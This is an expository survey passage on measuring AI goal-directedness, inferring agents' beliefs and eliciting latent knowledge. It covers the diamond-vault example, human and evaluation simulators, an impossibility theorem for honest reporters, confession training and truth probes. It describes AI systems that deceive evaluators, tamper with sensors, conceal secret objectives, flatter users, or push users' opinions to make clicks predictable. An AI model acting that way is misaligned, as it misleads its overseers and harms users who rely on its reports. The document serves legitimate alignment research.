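The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and checks whether the policy responds. This mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese. That alone does not show whether the mouse wants the cheese or wants to be on the right-hand square, so the experimenter also cuts some links between variables.

To find the goal, the experimenter stops a variable from affecting anything else. Suppose a coin toss, rather than where the mouse lands, now decides whether it gets cheese. If the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, its position was only a means to the cheese, but if it keeps adjusting, it cares about the position itself. Getting the cheese counts as a goal because the policy responds to where the cheese is, even though getting it affects nothing else in this scene.

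To confirm that the choice is a decision, the experimenter stops it from having any effect, for instance by moving the mouse to a random square whichever direction it chooses. If the mouse's policy no longer responds to the location of the cheese, the mouse was adapting because of the effects its choice would have.

Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, this procedure labels every decision and goal correctly. The most demanding assumption is that the agent adopts the best policy for the new situation after every change, so it must know about the change and have a sound way of making decisions.

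The labels also depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If the description leaves out the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as its goal. If a person and a robot assistant share exactly the same goal, it labels them as a single agent.

One application is content recommendation, where a system that maximizes clicks may push users toward extreme views because their clicks are then easier to predict. In 2021, Tom Everitt and colleagues suggested that developers instead reward the system for clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions. They argued from a causal diagram that the system would then have no incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such user models from past clicks. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the click data would change, then the user model, and then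 the system's policy. The policy would therefore adapt to how recommendations influence people, which is a sign of goal-directed influence under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

### Frozen policies and the training behind them

Suppose a robot mouse learns by trial and error in the original maze, and its developers then freeze its policy. The mouse now always goes right, wherever the cheese is, so it is not an agent under this definition. But if the developers moved the cheese and retrained the mouse, it would learn to go left, so the training process does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat thermostats the same way. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. Designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent.

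Retraining shows what the training process selects for, which may differ from what the frozen policy aims at. In a maze where the cheese is nearly always on the right, training could produce a policy that seeks cheese or one that seeks the right-hand square. If the cheese is then moved to the left, retraining would replace either policy with one that goes left.

A language model can adapt even when its weights are frozen, because a user can use the prompt to describe a change in its environment. The experimenter can then test the model itself, but only if it understands the description and believes it.

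### An uninformed mouse

Kenton and colleagues state that the mouse must be aware of each change, and suggest that it could learn from repeated trials. If it does not adapt, though, the experimenter has to work out whether it failed to learn or had no reason to care. The table shows four mice that all go right in the original maze and what each does after a single change.

| Mouse | The cheese moves to the left | The ice reverses most moves |
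|---|---|---|
| Wants cheese and knows about the change | Left | Left |
| Wants cheese but never notices that it moved | Right | Left |
| Likes the right-hand square and ignores cheese | Right | Left |
| Goes right out of habit | Right | Right |

Changing the ice exposes the mouse with the habit, because the other three want to land on the right and now have to set off to the left to get there. This does not distinguish the mouse with an outdated belief from the mouse with a different goal. Showing them the cheese on the left might, since a mouse that sees it and still goes right probably does not want it. But saying that the mouse sees the cheese is a claim about its beliefs, and the experimenter needs evidence for that claim besides the choice the test is meant to explain. More trials may not help either, because a mouse that ignores cheese has little reason to learn where it is.

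A mouse that does adapt is better evidence, though still not conclusive. Consider a mouse that hates cheese and wrongly believes that the ice reverses three moves in four. It expects to meet cheese 30% of the time if it goes right and 70% if it goes left, so it goes right. When the cheese moves to the left, the mouse goes left too, as would a mouse that likes cheese and understands the ice. An experimenter who changed only the cheese's location would wrongly conclude that the mouse likes cheese. Telling the mouse the truth about the ice would reveal the mistake, because it would then go left while the cheese was still on the right.

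### Agents and devices

Another approach is to ask which kind of explanation suits a system's behavior, without changing the world it acts in. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) compares device explanations, which list the system's response to each input, with agent explanations, which name a goal and derive the responses from it. For a thermostat, the device explanation "heat the room when it is below the set temperature" is about as simple as the agent explanation "keep the room near the set temperature". For the network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo, the device explanation is an enormous list of numbers, while the agent explanation is that its goal is to win.

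If both kinds of explanation start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behavior) = P(behavior | agent) / [P(behavior | agent) + P(behavior | device)].

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a walled grid with four colored balloons. In their model, an agent wants to reach one of the balloons and usually takes a shortest route. A device reacts only to its own last move and to whatever is in the square ahead. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favor of an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, they overwhelmingly favored a device. An agent was still the better explanation when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach by reacting only to nearby squares.

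In one run the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, turned around before reaching it and went to the green one. The agent explanation did much better than the device explanation if agents could switch goals partway, but worse if they could not. A false belief would also explain the walk, since the triangle may have wanted the green balloon all along and misremembered where it was. The general theory of Orseau and colleagues allows agents to be uncertain about their environment, but in this experiment they gave every agent a correct map, so the agent explanation could account for the turn only as a change of goal.

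Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to this approach. First, when a system has very few possible behaviors, stating its goal is no shorter than describing what it does. For example, "get the cheese" is no shorter than "go right". Second, the approach considers only what a system actually does, so it may count the rock in the pipe as an agent because it is the ideal size to stop the water. Their own test avoids both problems, but it requires experiments that the subject knows about.

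### Scoring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a score. Their maze has no ice, and the mouse can see which side the cheese is on. For each level of success a mouse could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that the policy reflects only the goal and the mouse's competence. They then find which of these policies best predicts the mouse's moves. The score is the average log probability that this policy gives to the moves, minus the average log probability that a coin toss would give them.

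For a mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best policy also does so 80% of the time. Its average log probability is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50,

and the coin's is ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure treats pursuing and avoiding an outcome alike. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance. The sign would still depend on what the mouse believes. A mouse that wants cheese but always mistakes left for right would score −0.69, the same as one that deliberately avoids it.

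They also scored perfect walkers in a small simulated world as the target widened from one square to four. The score for the true goal fell, since reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. When a program searched for the goal that best predicted the walk, the score stayed high. The walker always went to the nearest target squares, so a goal that rewarded only those squares predicted its moves better than the true goal.

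Like the test of Kenton and colleagues, the score depends on the choice of variables. Any system that behaves predictably gets the top score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so scoring a language model on the text it outputs would reveal little. The score also describes behavior only in the situations the system usually meets. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move leads them to spend their time in different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that scoring a system under interventions could help separate its true goals from ones that merely happen to fit its behavior, but they leave this to later work.

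On the other hand, their score avoids an arbitrary choice in Kenton and colleagues' method, which requires someone to decide which variables are mechanisms. Under that method, the same mouse in the same maze counts as an agent if the description includes mechanism variables but not if it omits them.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, wandering at random reaches it as well as any other behavior. Even with ordinary cheese, the mouse may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness only shows how well a formal model fits a system.

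This argument is convincing for behavior in a single setting, but experiments can settle some of these ambiguities. For example, someone can swap the piece of cheese for another or feed the mouse first. Each experiment rules out only some of the rival goals, but that may be enough to predict what the mouse will do in the situations that matter.

Rajcic and Søgaard are just as skeptical about finding goals in a network's activations. They discuss a 2024 study in which Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera trained classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether it had been trained on sparse or dense feedback, treating sparse feedback as the mark of goal-directedness. Such a classifier detects a type of training, and equating that with having a goal requires a further assumption.

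Everitt and colleagues try to separate a lack of willingness from a lack of ability. They measure an AI model's abilities in controlled settings, calculate how well it would do on a larger task if it used them fully, and compare that with how well it actually does. Suppose a model completes each of two independent steps 90% of the time when it gets them separately. With full effort, it should complete both 81% of the time. If it manages only 50%, they attribute the gap to a lack of goal-directedness. In 2025, they reported that most of the language models they tested fell short in this way. But a model that wrongly thought it had finished after the first step would show the same gap, however much it wanted to complete the task.

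### Belief and goal as one object

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) interprets a system's beliefs and goals jointly instead of trying to separate them using behavior. Each interpretation is a "teleo-environment", which is an environment the system might believe it is in, together with a signal that marks success. An interpretation is permissible if the system's policy gives the highest possible chance of at least one success in that environment. In IRL the observer usually fixes the environment and varies the goal, whereas this method varies both together and ignores the real environment.

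Every system has at least one permissible interpretation, in which success does not depend on what the system does, so every policy is optimal, even a stone's. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), proves that a system has an interpretation that fits no other system if and only if its behavior involves no randomness. In that interpretation, the system believes that the slightest departure from what it does would make success impossible. These interpretations resemble the indifferent and greedy Alices, but they put the arbitrary part into the agent's beliefs as well as its goal.

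McGregor and colleagues see this as a challenge to *Agents and Devices*, because it means that we can't recognize agents by any special pattern of behavior. A test like the one with the balloons can still work, but only because the experimenters decided beforehand which goals and reactions were plausible.

One of their examples shows how part of an agent's goal can become part of its beliefs. A player in a two-round game needs to succeed at least once. She succeeds in the first round with probability 0.9 and moves to room X, where action A would bring a second success. If she fails, she moves to room Y, where only action B brings success. She cannot tell the rooms apart and does not learn whether she has already succeeded. She should choose B, since A could only bring a success she no longer needs.

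An observer can explain the player's choice by saying that she is sure she is in room Y and wants to succeed in this round, or that she correctly gives room X a probability of 0.9 and cares only about her first success. McGregor and colleagues prove that both ways of updating beliefs are always available for an agent with unlimited memory and computing power. If such an agent acts optimally at the start, an observer can sensibly describe it as ruling out every possibility in which it has already succeeded, even though it has seen no evidence against them.

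Their framework does not rank the interpretations. They admit that explaining a real agent's behavior by a supposed fear of departing from it will rarely be useful, and they suspect that limits on memory and computation will help identify better explanations.

### Recovering beliefs from a known goal

An observer who knows an agent's goal can learn a great deal about its beliefs by changing its environment. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) assumes that the observer knows the agent's utility function and sees its policy in a very large set of altered environments. The agent knows how each environment differs from the original. Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent acts optimally in all of them, then in almost every decision problem its policies determine a complete causal model of the variables that affect its utility, including which variables cause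 which and with what probabilities. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as when a variable changes how widely outcomes vary but never their average.

The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. In the umbrella example, suppose the observer knows that Ana loses 8 units of utility if she gets wet and 2 if she carries the umbrella. She gives rain a probability of 0.1, so she leaves the umbrella at home. Now suppose she learns that a machine will leave the weather alone with probability q and will otherwise make it rain. Her probability of rain becomes 0.1q + (1 − q), and she carries the umbrella when 8 times this probability exceeds 2, which happens when q is below 5/6.

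The observer sees only that she switches at q = 5/6. At that point her probability of rain must be 2/8, or 0.25, so the observer solves

p × 5/6 + 1/6 = 0.25

and gets p = 0.1, which is her belief about the natural weather. An observer who wrongly thought that getting wet costs her 4 would put the probability at the switch at 0.5 and conclude that p = 0.4.

If the chances of rain were known, as with the coin toss that separated Ana from Dora, the observer could check the ratio of the two costs. But this works only if Ana believes what she is told about those chances and about the machine. As with the mouse, the method replaces an assumption about the agent's goal with one about what the agent knows.

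Similar experiments reveal beliefs about causes. If someone tampers with a barometer so that it reads low, the chance of rain stays the same. An agent that understands this and knows about the tampering will ignore the reading, while one that thinks low readings cause rain will take an umbrella.

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also prove a version for agents that perform almost as well as possible in every altered environment. The recovered model is then approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the agent's shortfall when that shortfall is small. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables, they recovered approximate causal models from the simulated agents' choices.

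The theorem concerns agents that do well across all these changes, so the beliefs it recovers are close to the truth. An agent that causes harm through a false belief does not meet this condition. Ana's switching point would reveal her belief even if it were wrong, but only because the example assumes she acts on it without error. The theorem shows that someone could work out an agent's causal model from its complete set of policies, but not that the agent stores this model as a separate part of its internal computation.

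The theorem covers only decisions like Ana's, which don't change the relevant part of the world. That excludes the mouse's choice, because it changes the mouse's position, which affects whether the mouse gets the cheese. Richens and Everitt expected they could remove this restriction, and in 2025 they and two colleagues proved a related result for agents whose actions do change their environment. If such an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an observer can use its policy to extract a model of how its environment behaves. The observer assigns the goals, so if the agent pursued a different one, the extracted model would not match its beliefs.

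## Training a model to report what it believes

The methods described so far infer an agent's beliefs from its choices. A language model can also answer questions about its beliefs, but its answers are actions too, so they depend on its goals as well as its beliefs. A model that aims to please its questioner may say things it believes are false. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it believes about matters its questioners cannot check.

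### The guarded vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces the problem using the example of a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery to keep thieves out. The system's core is a predictor, which takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system looks for actions whose predicted video would look good to a person.

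People can follow the video, but many of the action sequences are too complicated for them to understand. One sequence might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still appear to show the diamond in place. The predictor must somehow represent the tampering, because the tampering is why the camera will show a diamond. If people could ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there and get an honest answer, they could reject that sequence.

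The developers add a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions. They train it on simple cases where they are sure what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly in cases they cannot follow.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator reports what the predictor believes. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator reports what a human judge would conclude from the actions and the predicted video. If a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

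In the training cases, people always know what happened, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. Their scores therefore don't distinguish a reporter that aims to be honest from one that aims to satisfy the judge. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator scores higher, because it reproduces their mistakes.

Both reporters use the same predictor, so they draw on the same beliefs and differ only in their aim. Someone who is told that the diamond is safe and later finds it gone cannot tell from the answer whether the predictor was wrong or the reporter was a human simulator.

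### Harder training questions

Christiano and colleagues look for solutions through a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker tries to describe a case where it would produce a bad reporter. A method survives only if the breaker cannot find such a case.

The builder might ask one person to tamper with the camera and label the result, while another person only watches. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws. The first person exploits flaw 9, and the second checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates the second person gets the question wrong. The breaker responds by proposing a reporter that simulates a tireless person who checks all 100 flaws. It answers every training question correctly but misses tampering that relies on physics no human understands.

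Next, the builder might have AI assistants teach people the missing physics. But training a network can be a more efficient way to discover patterns than any research people could follow. The predictor may then have learned things that even the assisted people do not know, and a reporter that simulates those people would miss them.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that uses pairs of worlds. In one world the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera to show the same picture. The human simulator must give the same answers in both, so developers could count against it by rewarding reporters whose answers differ. However, a reporter could also earn the reward by letting an irrelevant hidden detail change its answers.

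### Honest and truthful answers

In 2026, a group of researchers turned ELK into a mathematical problem and proved a limit on what training can guarantee. Their definitions are easiest to follow with the example of an AI that reports whether it is raining on a remote summit. The AI has radar data and a picture from a webcam on the summit, but its developers have only the picture.

The webcam picture is an observable variable, meaning the developers can see its value. The rain is a latent variable, which they cannot see and have to infer.

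The researchers define an agent as a rule that assigns a policy to every version of the environment, such as one with a wetter climate or a broken webcam. This fits the causal tests for agents, which check whether a policy adapts to such changes. An agent is robustly capable on a set of versions if its policy in each version is the best possible for a particular goal.

An answer is truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it names the possibility that the reporter considers most likely. A reporter that gives rain a probability of 0.4, snow 0.35 and dry weather 0.25 is honest if it answers "rain", even though it thinks it probably isn't raining. The definition of honesty could instead require all three probabilities, but it uses single answers because language models usually make plain assertions.

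A football referee can be honest without being truthful in two ways. He may lack the information he needs, as when his linesmen are right 99% of the time and he repeats one of their wrong calls. Or he may have the information and misjudge it, as when his linesmen are always right but he overrules them because he thinks they have taken bribes.

Honesty and truthfulness coincide when neither problem arises, that is, when the agent's observations are enough to settle the question and the agent is capable enough to have learned how its environment works. The proof uses Richens and Everitt's theorem that such an agent's causal model is close to the truth, so it also applies only to decisions that leave the relevant part of the world unchanged. A weather report meets this restriction, since it does not affect the rain. The condition on observations is harder to meet, because the observations must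 rule out every other answer. Reports from linesmen who are right 99% of the time do not meet it, and neither do readings from real radar.

Rewarding true answers can encourage honesty even without this condition. If a true answer earns one point, a reporter that wants points and gives rain a probability of 0.95 expects 0.95 points for saying "rain" and 0.05 for saying "dry", so it does best by answering honestly. However, whoever gives out the points has to know which answer is true.

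*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses the same distinction to test language models. It puts a model under pressure to lie. It then asks about the same claim three times without pressure and treats consistent answers as the model's belief. A model lies if its answer under pressure contradicts that belief, whether or not the belief is true. This assumes that models answer honestly when they aren't under pressure. A human simulator would pass as honest if it said what people would conclude, whether or not it was under pressure.

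There is also some evidence that training a model to be honest requires labels that match its beliefs. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short dialogues in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said correctly whether its answer had been true. They then gave it tasks with an objective to keep secret, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when they cost far more. Before the training, the model always denied having such an objective when asked. Afterward, it nearly always admitted it, and it almost never confessed to an objective it did not have.

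To separate belief from truth, they built another training set from hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, usually giving the same answer. When they trained the model to call that answer false, which was truthful, most of the improvement in the secret-objective tasks disappeared. Much of it returned when they trained the model to call the answer true, which matched its apparent belief.

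This is good evidence that truthful labels can fail to teach honesty when the model believes something else, assuming that its repeated wrong answers reflect a belief and not just a habit. The training also made the model less likely to follow its system prompt when a user's instruction conflicted with it. It did so 61% of the time, down from 72%. The model may therefore have made some of its confessions because it was less obedient to the order to keep the secret, although Li and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause.

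### The impossibility theorem

Suppose the developers of the weather reporter give it a point whenever its answer matches what they conclude from the webcam. Suppose also that the webcam works throughout training, so their conclusions are never wrong. The researchers proved in four steps that even this perfect feedback does not guarantee an honest reporter.

1. Two goals fit the training equally well. One is to state the actual weather, and the other is to state what the developers will conclude. Since the developers are always right during training, the same policies are best for both goals.
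2. The goals conflict elsewhere. There is at least one situation outside training in which the developers would be wrong, and there the best policy for the second goal does very badly by the first.
3. Some agent pursues the second goal with full competence everywhere. It understands the weather, the radar and the webcam, and during training it is also robustly capable with respect to the first goal.
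4. The training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. It could therefore produce this one.

The researchers call this agent an evaluation simulator. It is a human simulator whose evaluator need not be human.

After training, the webcam freezes on a picture of blue sky while the radar shows heavy rain. An honest reporter and an evaluation simulator both give rain a probability of 0.95, and both are sure that the developers will conclude it is dry. Under the honest reporter's goal, saying "rain" has an expected score of 0.95 and saying "dry" has 0.05, so it says "rain". Under the evaluation simulator's goal, "rain" has an expected score of 0 and "dry" has 1, so it says "dry".

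A third reporter is honest but trusts the webcam more than the radar, and does not know that the webcam has frozen.

| Reporter | Raining, webcam works | Raining, webcam frozen on blue sky |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, understands the webcam has frozen | Rain | Rain |
| Evaluation simulator, understands the webcam has frozen | Rain | Dry |
| Honest, trusts the frozen webcam | Rain | Dry |

The last two reporters give the same answers, the evaluation simulator because of its goal and the honest reporter because of a false belief. Telling the reporter that the webcam has frozen might distinguish them. The honest reporter would turn to the radar and say "rain", while the evaluation simulator would still say "dry", as long as it thought the developers did not know about the webcam. But if the simulator inferred that whoever sent the message knew, it would also say "rain".

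Mistakes during training can make an honest reporter score lower than an evaluation simulator. Suppose the webcam freezes on 10 of 100 training days, it rains on all 10, and the developers mark "dry" as correct each time. A reporter that says "rain" on those days scores 90, while an evaluation simulator scores 100. The researchers prove that if an agent can learn to predict such mistakes, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes do not have this effect, because an agent that cannot predict them scores best by answering honestly.

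The evaluator can also be another AI model. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents a way to train models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI applied this method to GPT-5 in a quarter of its training runs on ordinary tasks. GPT-5 did the task and then reported any violations of the safety policy, and a separate language model judged the report. An accurate report earned the same reward whether or not GPT-5 had broken the rules, which removes one reason to lie. But the reward depends on the judge's verdict, so GPT-5 could learn to confess only what the judge would notice.

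### What the theorem leaves open

The proof relies heavily on indifference, the assumption that the training method could produce any agent that does well in training. If one of those agents is dishonest, then the method could produce a dishonest agent. The more informative part of the result is that a dishonest agent still does well in training when the labels are perfect. The theorem gives no probability that training will produce this agent, and real training methods may favor some kinds of agents over others.

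Developers can try to get a direct translator rather than a human simulator by favoring simple reporters. A human simulator needs a model of how people reason, while a direct translator only has to find where the predictor represents each fact. Christiano and colleagues object that the predictor may be so large and unfamiliar that translating it takes more instructions than simulating a person. Rewarding speed has a similar problem, but they consider it more promising because the direct translator can reuse the predictor's work.

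Another idea is to penalize reporters that rely on late stages of the predictor's computation. The direct translator can report a theft as soon as the predictor has worked out that it will happen, but the human simulator has to wait for the predicted video. The breaker responds with a case in which a thief first hacks the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the hack succeeds, the predictor can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it. A reporter can then answer before an honest one by saying "safe" as soon as it learns either that the diamond is safe or that people will think it is.

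These counterexamples show that the proposed penalties do not guarantee honesty, but not that they would usually fail. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however the predictor reasons, but they acknowledge that training on easy questions might be enough in practice.

The theorem also does not rule out methods that use evidence from inside the model. The two reporters may give the same answers during training but compute them differently. Unsupervised truth probes, for example, look for signs of belief in a model's activations without using human labels.

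The theorem assumes that the developers and the model divide the world into the same variables. A real weather model might track pressure and humidity at millions of points and have no variable for rain on the summit. To answer honestly about rain, it would have to translate between the two descriptions, and it may be unclear which translation is correct. Christiano and colleagues regard this mismatch as a central difficulty of ELK, so the theorem shows that there is no guarantee even in an easier version of the problem.

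*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes to favor honesty through the form of the training data. The design would record most text as something a person said, such as "the developer wrote that the summit is dry", and keep the plain form "the summit is dry" for direct measurements, proofs and hypotheses. The model must also estimate the probability that each claim someone makes is true. Users would then ask about the plain statement, and would use a different form to ask what people would say.

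This would give the direct translator and the human simulator separate questions to answer. The approach works only if the plain form keeps its intended meaning on topics where the data contain no direct measurements. Bengio and colleagues expect this because one fact can explain what many different people say, but they treat it as an assumption to test. They concede that ELK is not fully solved, since a model may have beliefs it cannot put into words. Their safety argument does not need a full solution, because it relies on dangerous predictors being rare and training not favoring them.

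### Describing a better evaluator

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, use a different method that could work even if the model aims to satisfy its evaluator. During training, they label each example with a description of the evaluator that gave the feedback. Afterward, they label each question with a description of a better evaluator that the model has never encountered.

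The developers of the weather reporter could label some training examples "the evaluator sees only the webcam" and others "the evaluator also has a rain gauge". After training, they would use the label "the evaluator knows the actual weather". If an evaluation simulator based its output on this label, it would report rain when it was raining, even if the webcam had frozen on blue sky, because an evaluator who knew the actual weather would conclude that it was raining.

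Harris and colleagues tested the method in two small experiments. In the first, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on progressive and conservative responses to political prompts. Each response had a label describing the viewpoint behind it. They then gave the model a new label that called for unbiased treatment, and an AI grader compared its responses to prompts from opposite sides. The grader judged 64.8% of the pairs even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with randomly shuffled labels, so the benefit did not come just from adding text to the prompt.

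The original model, given the same instruction but none of the biased training, scored 82.0%, although it also refused more often. The labels made up for a little under half of the damage done by the biased data. They could still be useful when better data do not exist, but in this experiment the original model gave more even-handed responses. The grader came from the same model family that wrote the training responses, which Harris and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the gains.

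The second experiment concerned flattery. A user gave an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to say whether it was correct. If the user claimed, for example, that 3 + 4 = 8, the model earned 1 point for saying the answer was wrong and s points for agreeing. s varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the model saw a label showing how easily the evaluator could be swayed, from 33% for the lowest s to 100% for the highest. After training, Harris and colleagues set the label to 0%.

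| Training | Agreed with a wrong answer | Judged the answer correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% of problems | 52.6% |
| Without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| With shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| With correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

About half of the users' answers were wrong, so the model without labels accepted nearly all of them. The average value of s was 1, so a model that could not see s earned as much on average by accepting a wrong answer as by rejecting it. The figures for correct labels are averages over nine training runs that differed only in their random starting point. In six runs the model learned to follow the label, and in the other three it continued to flatter the user.

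Neither experiment tests latent knowledge directly, because anyone can check a one-digit sum and even-handedness is not a hidden fact about the world. The test of flattery was also fairly easy to pass. Training already rewarded the model for rejecting wrong answers at every label under 67%, where s was below 1, so the model only had to continue this pattern at a label of 0%. The weather reporter would have to apply the standard of an evaluator who knows things that none of its training evaluators knew, which is harder.

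One objection that Harris and colleagues discuss is that their method's labels may describe the evaluators inaccurately, and the model may learn from those errors. They reply that describing how people gave their feedback is easier than giving feedback that is always right.

The other objection is that the model may not believe the final label. If every evaluator in training relied on the webcam, a weather reporter might assume that the supposedly all-knowing evaluator does too, and still say "dry". Harris and colleagues argue that the model has a reason to take the labels seriously, because doing so helps it predict the feedback during training, but they are unsure whether it would also take seriously a label describing an evaluator who does not exist.

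## Whether a truth probe reads the truth or the expected answer

A model trained to answer honestly may still adapt its answers to its evaluator. A truth probe instead uses the model's activations as it processes a statement to score how likely the statement is to be true. If a model believes one thing and says another, the probe might reveal the belief. But probes learn from examples, and in many sets of examples the truth coincides with something else the model represents, such as what people think or what the task calls for.

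### Searching for consistency

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a model's beliefs without using any labels, since people cannot label questions they are unable to answer. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two versions of it, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The model processes both. From the activations, a probe calculates p₊, the probability that the "Yes" version is true, and p₋, the probability that the "No" version is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimize the average over all questions of

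[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The term on the left measures consistency. It is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation, so a probe that gave 0.5 to everything would minimize it. The term on the right measures confidence. It is zero only if at least one of the probabilities is zero, so a probe that gave zero to both versions would minimize it. Adding the terms penalizes both probes, with a loss of 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, and a loss of 1 for 0 and 0. A sensible pair such as 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of only 0.05, and 1 and 0 has a loss of zero.

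The pair 0 and 1 also has zero loss, so the method sorts answers into two groups without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both ways of labeling the groups and kept the better score, so a probe's accuracy could never fall below 50%.

Across five models and ten datasets, Burns and colleagues found that the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with correct labels. They also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions. This did not mislead most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA did not fall (82.1% before, 83.8% after). This would be expected if the wrong examples changed the model's answers but not its beliefs.

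### Other features that pass the test

The method assumes that few features other than truth are consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can be equally consistent by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version of every question with an even number of letters, and do the reverse for all other questions. The two probabilities always add up to one, and one of them is always zero, so the probe gets a perfect score.

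The proof shows that such probes are possible, but not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They took prompts asking whether a movie review was positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each. Many of the probes they trained on the language model Chinchilla told the two words apart perfectly but classified the reviews no better than chance.

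In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same results without detecting Alice's opinion, by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" after her name matched the one at the end of the prompt. In a further experiment with no such words to match, the prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic and always misclassifying those about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, nearly half of the probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given.

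Stricter tests of consistency may not help, because a character's beliefs can be just as consistent as the model's own. Representing the beliefs of many kinds of people also helps a model predict text from the internet. A probe could therefore track what a human judge would think, like the human simulator in the vault example.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that the probabilities of any claim and its negation add up to one. This holds for "this sentence is true" and also for "this sentence is true and commonly believed", so the property doesn't single out truth. When they tested contrast-consistent search on simple statements and their negations in LLaMA 30B, accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and the probes had usually learned to detect the word "not".

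Later methods have the same weakness. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes one that searches for a consistent set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another. The paper also reports a test designed to defeat the method, in which the poem counted as the better of two was whichever mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because the model did not already associate the sun with quality.

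In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods on political statements that differed in both accuracy and political leaning. Most methods picked up the leaning even when the researchers prompted for accuracy. None was reliable across their tests, not even the methods that learned from labeled examples of an easier task.

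### Labels that coincide

Training a probe on statements labeled true or false does not ensure that it detects truth. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes this way on statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects. The probes classified new statements about science with 81% to 83% accuracy. When the statements contained a negation, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original science statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%.

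The original training data contained almost no negations, so it could not distinguish "true" from "true and not negated". Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that would have fit the data equally well, including "true and easily verified online" and "believed by most Westerners".

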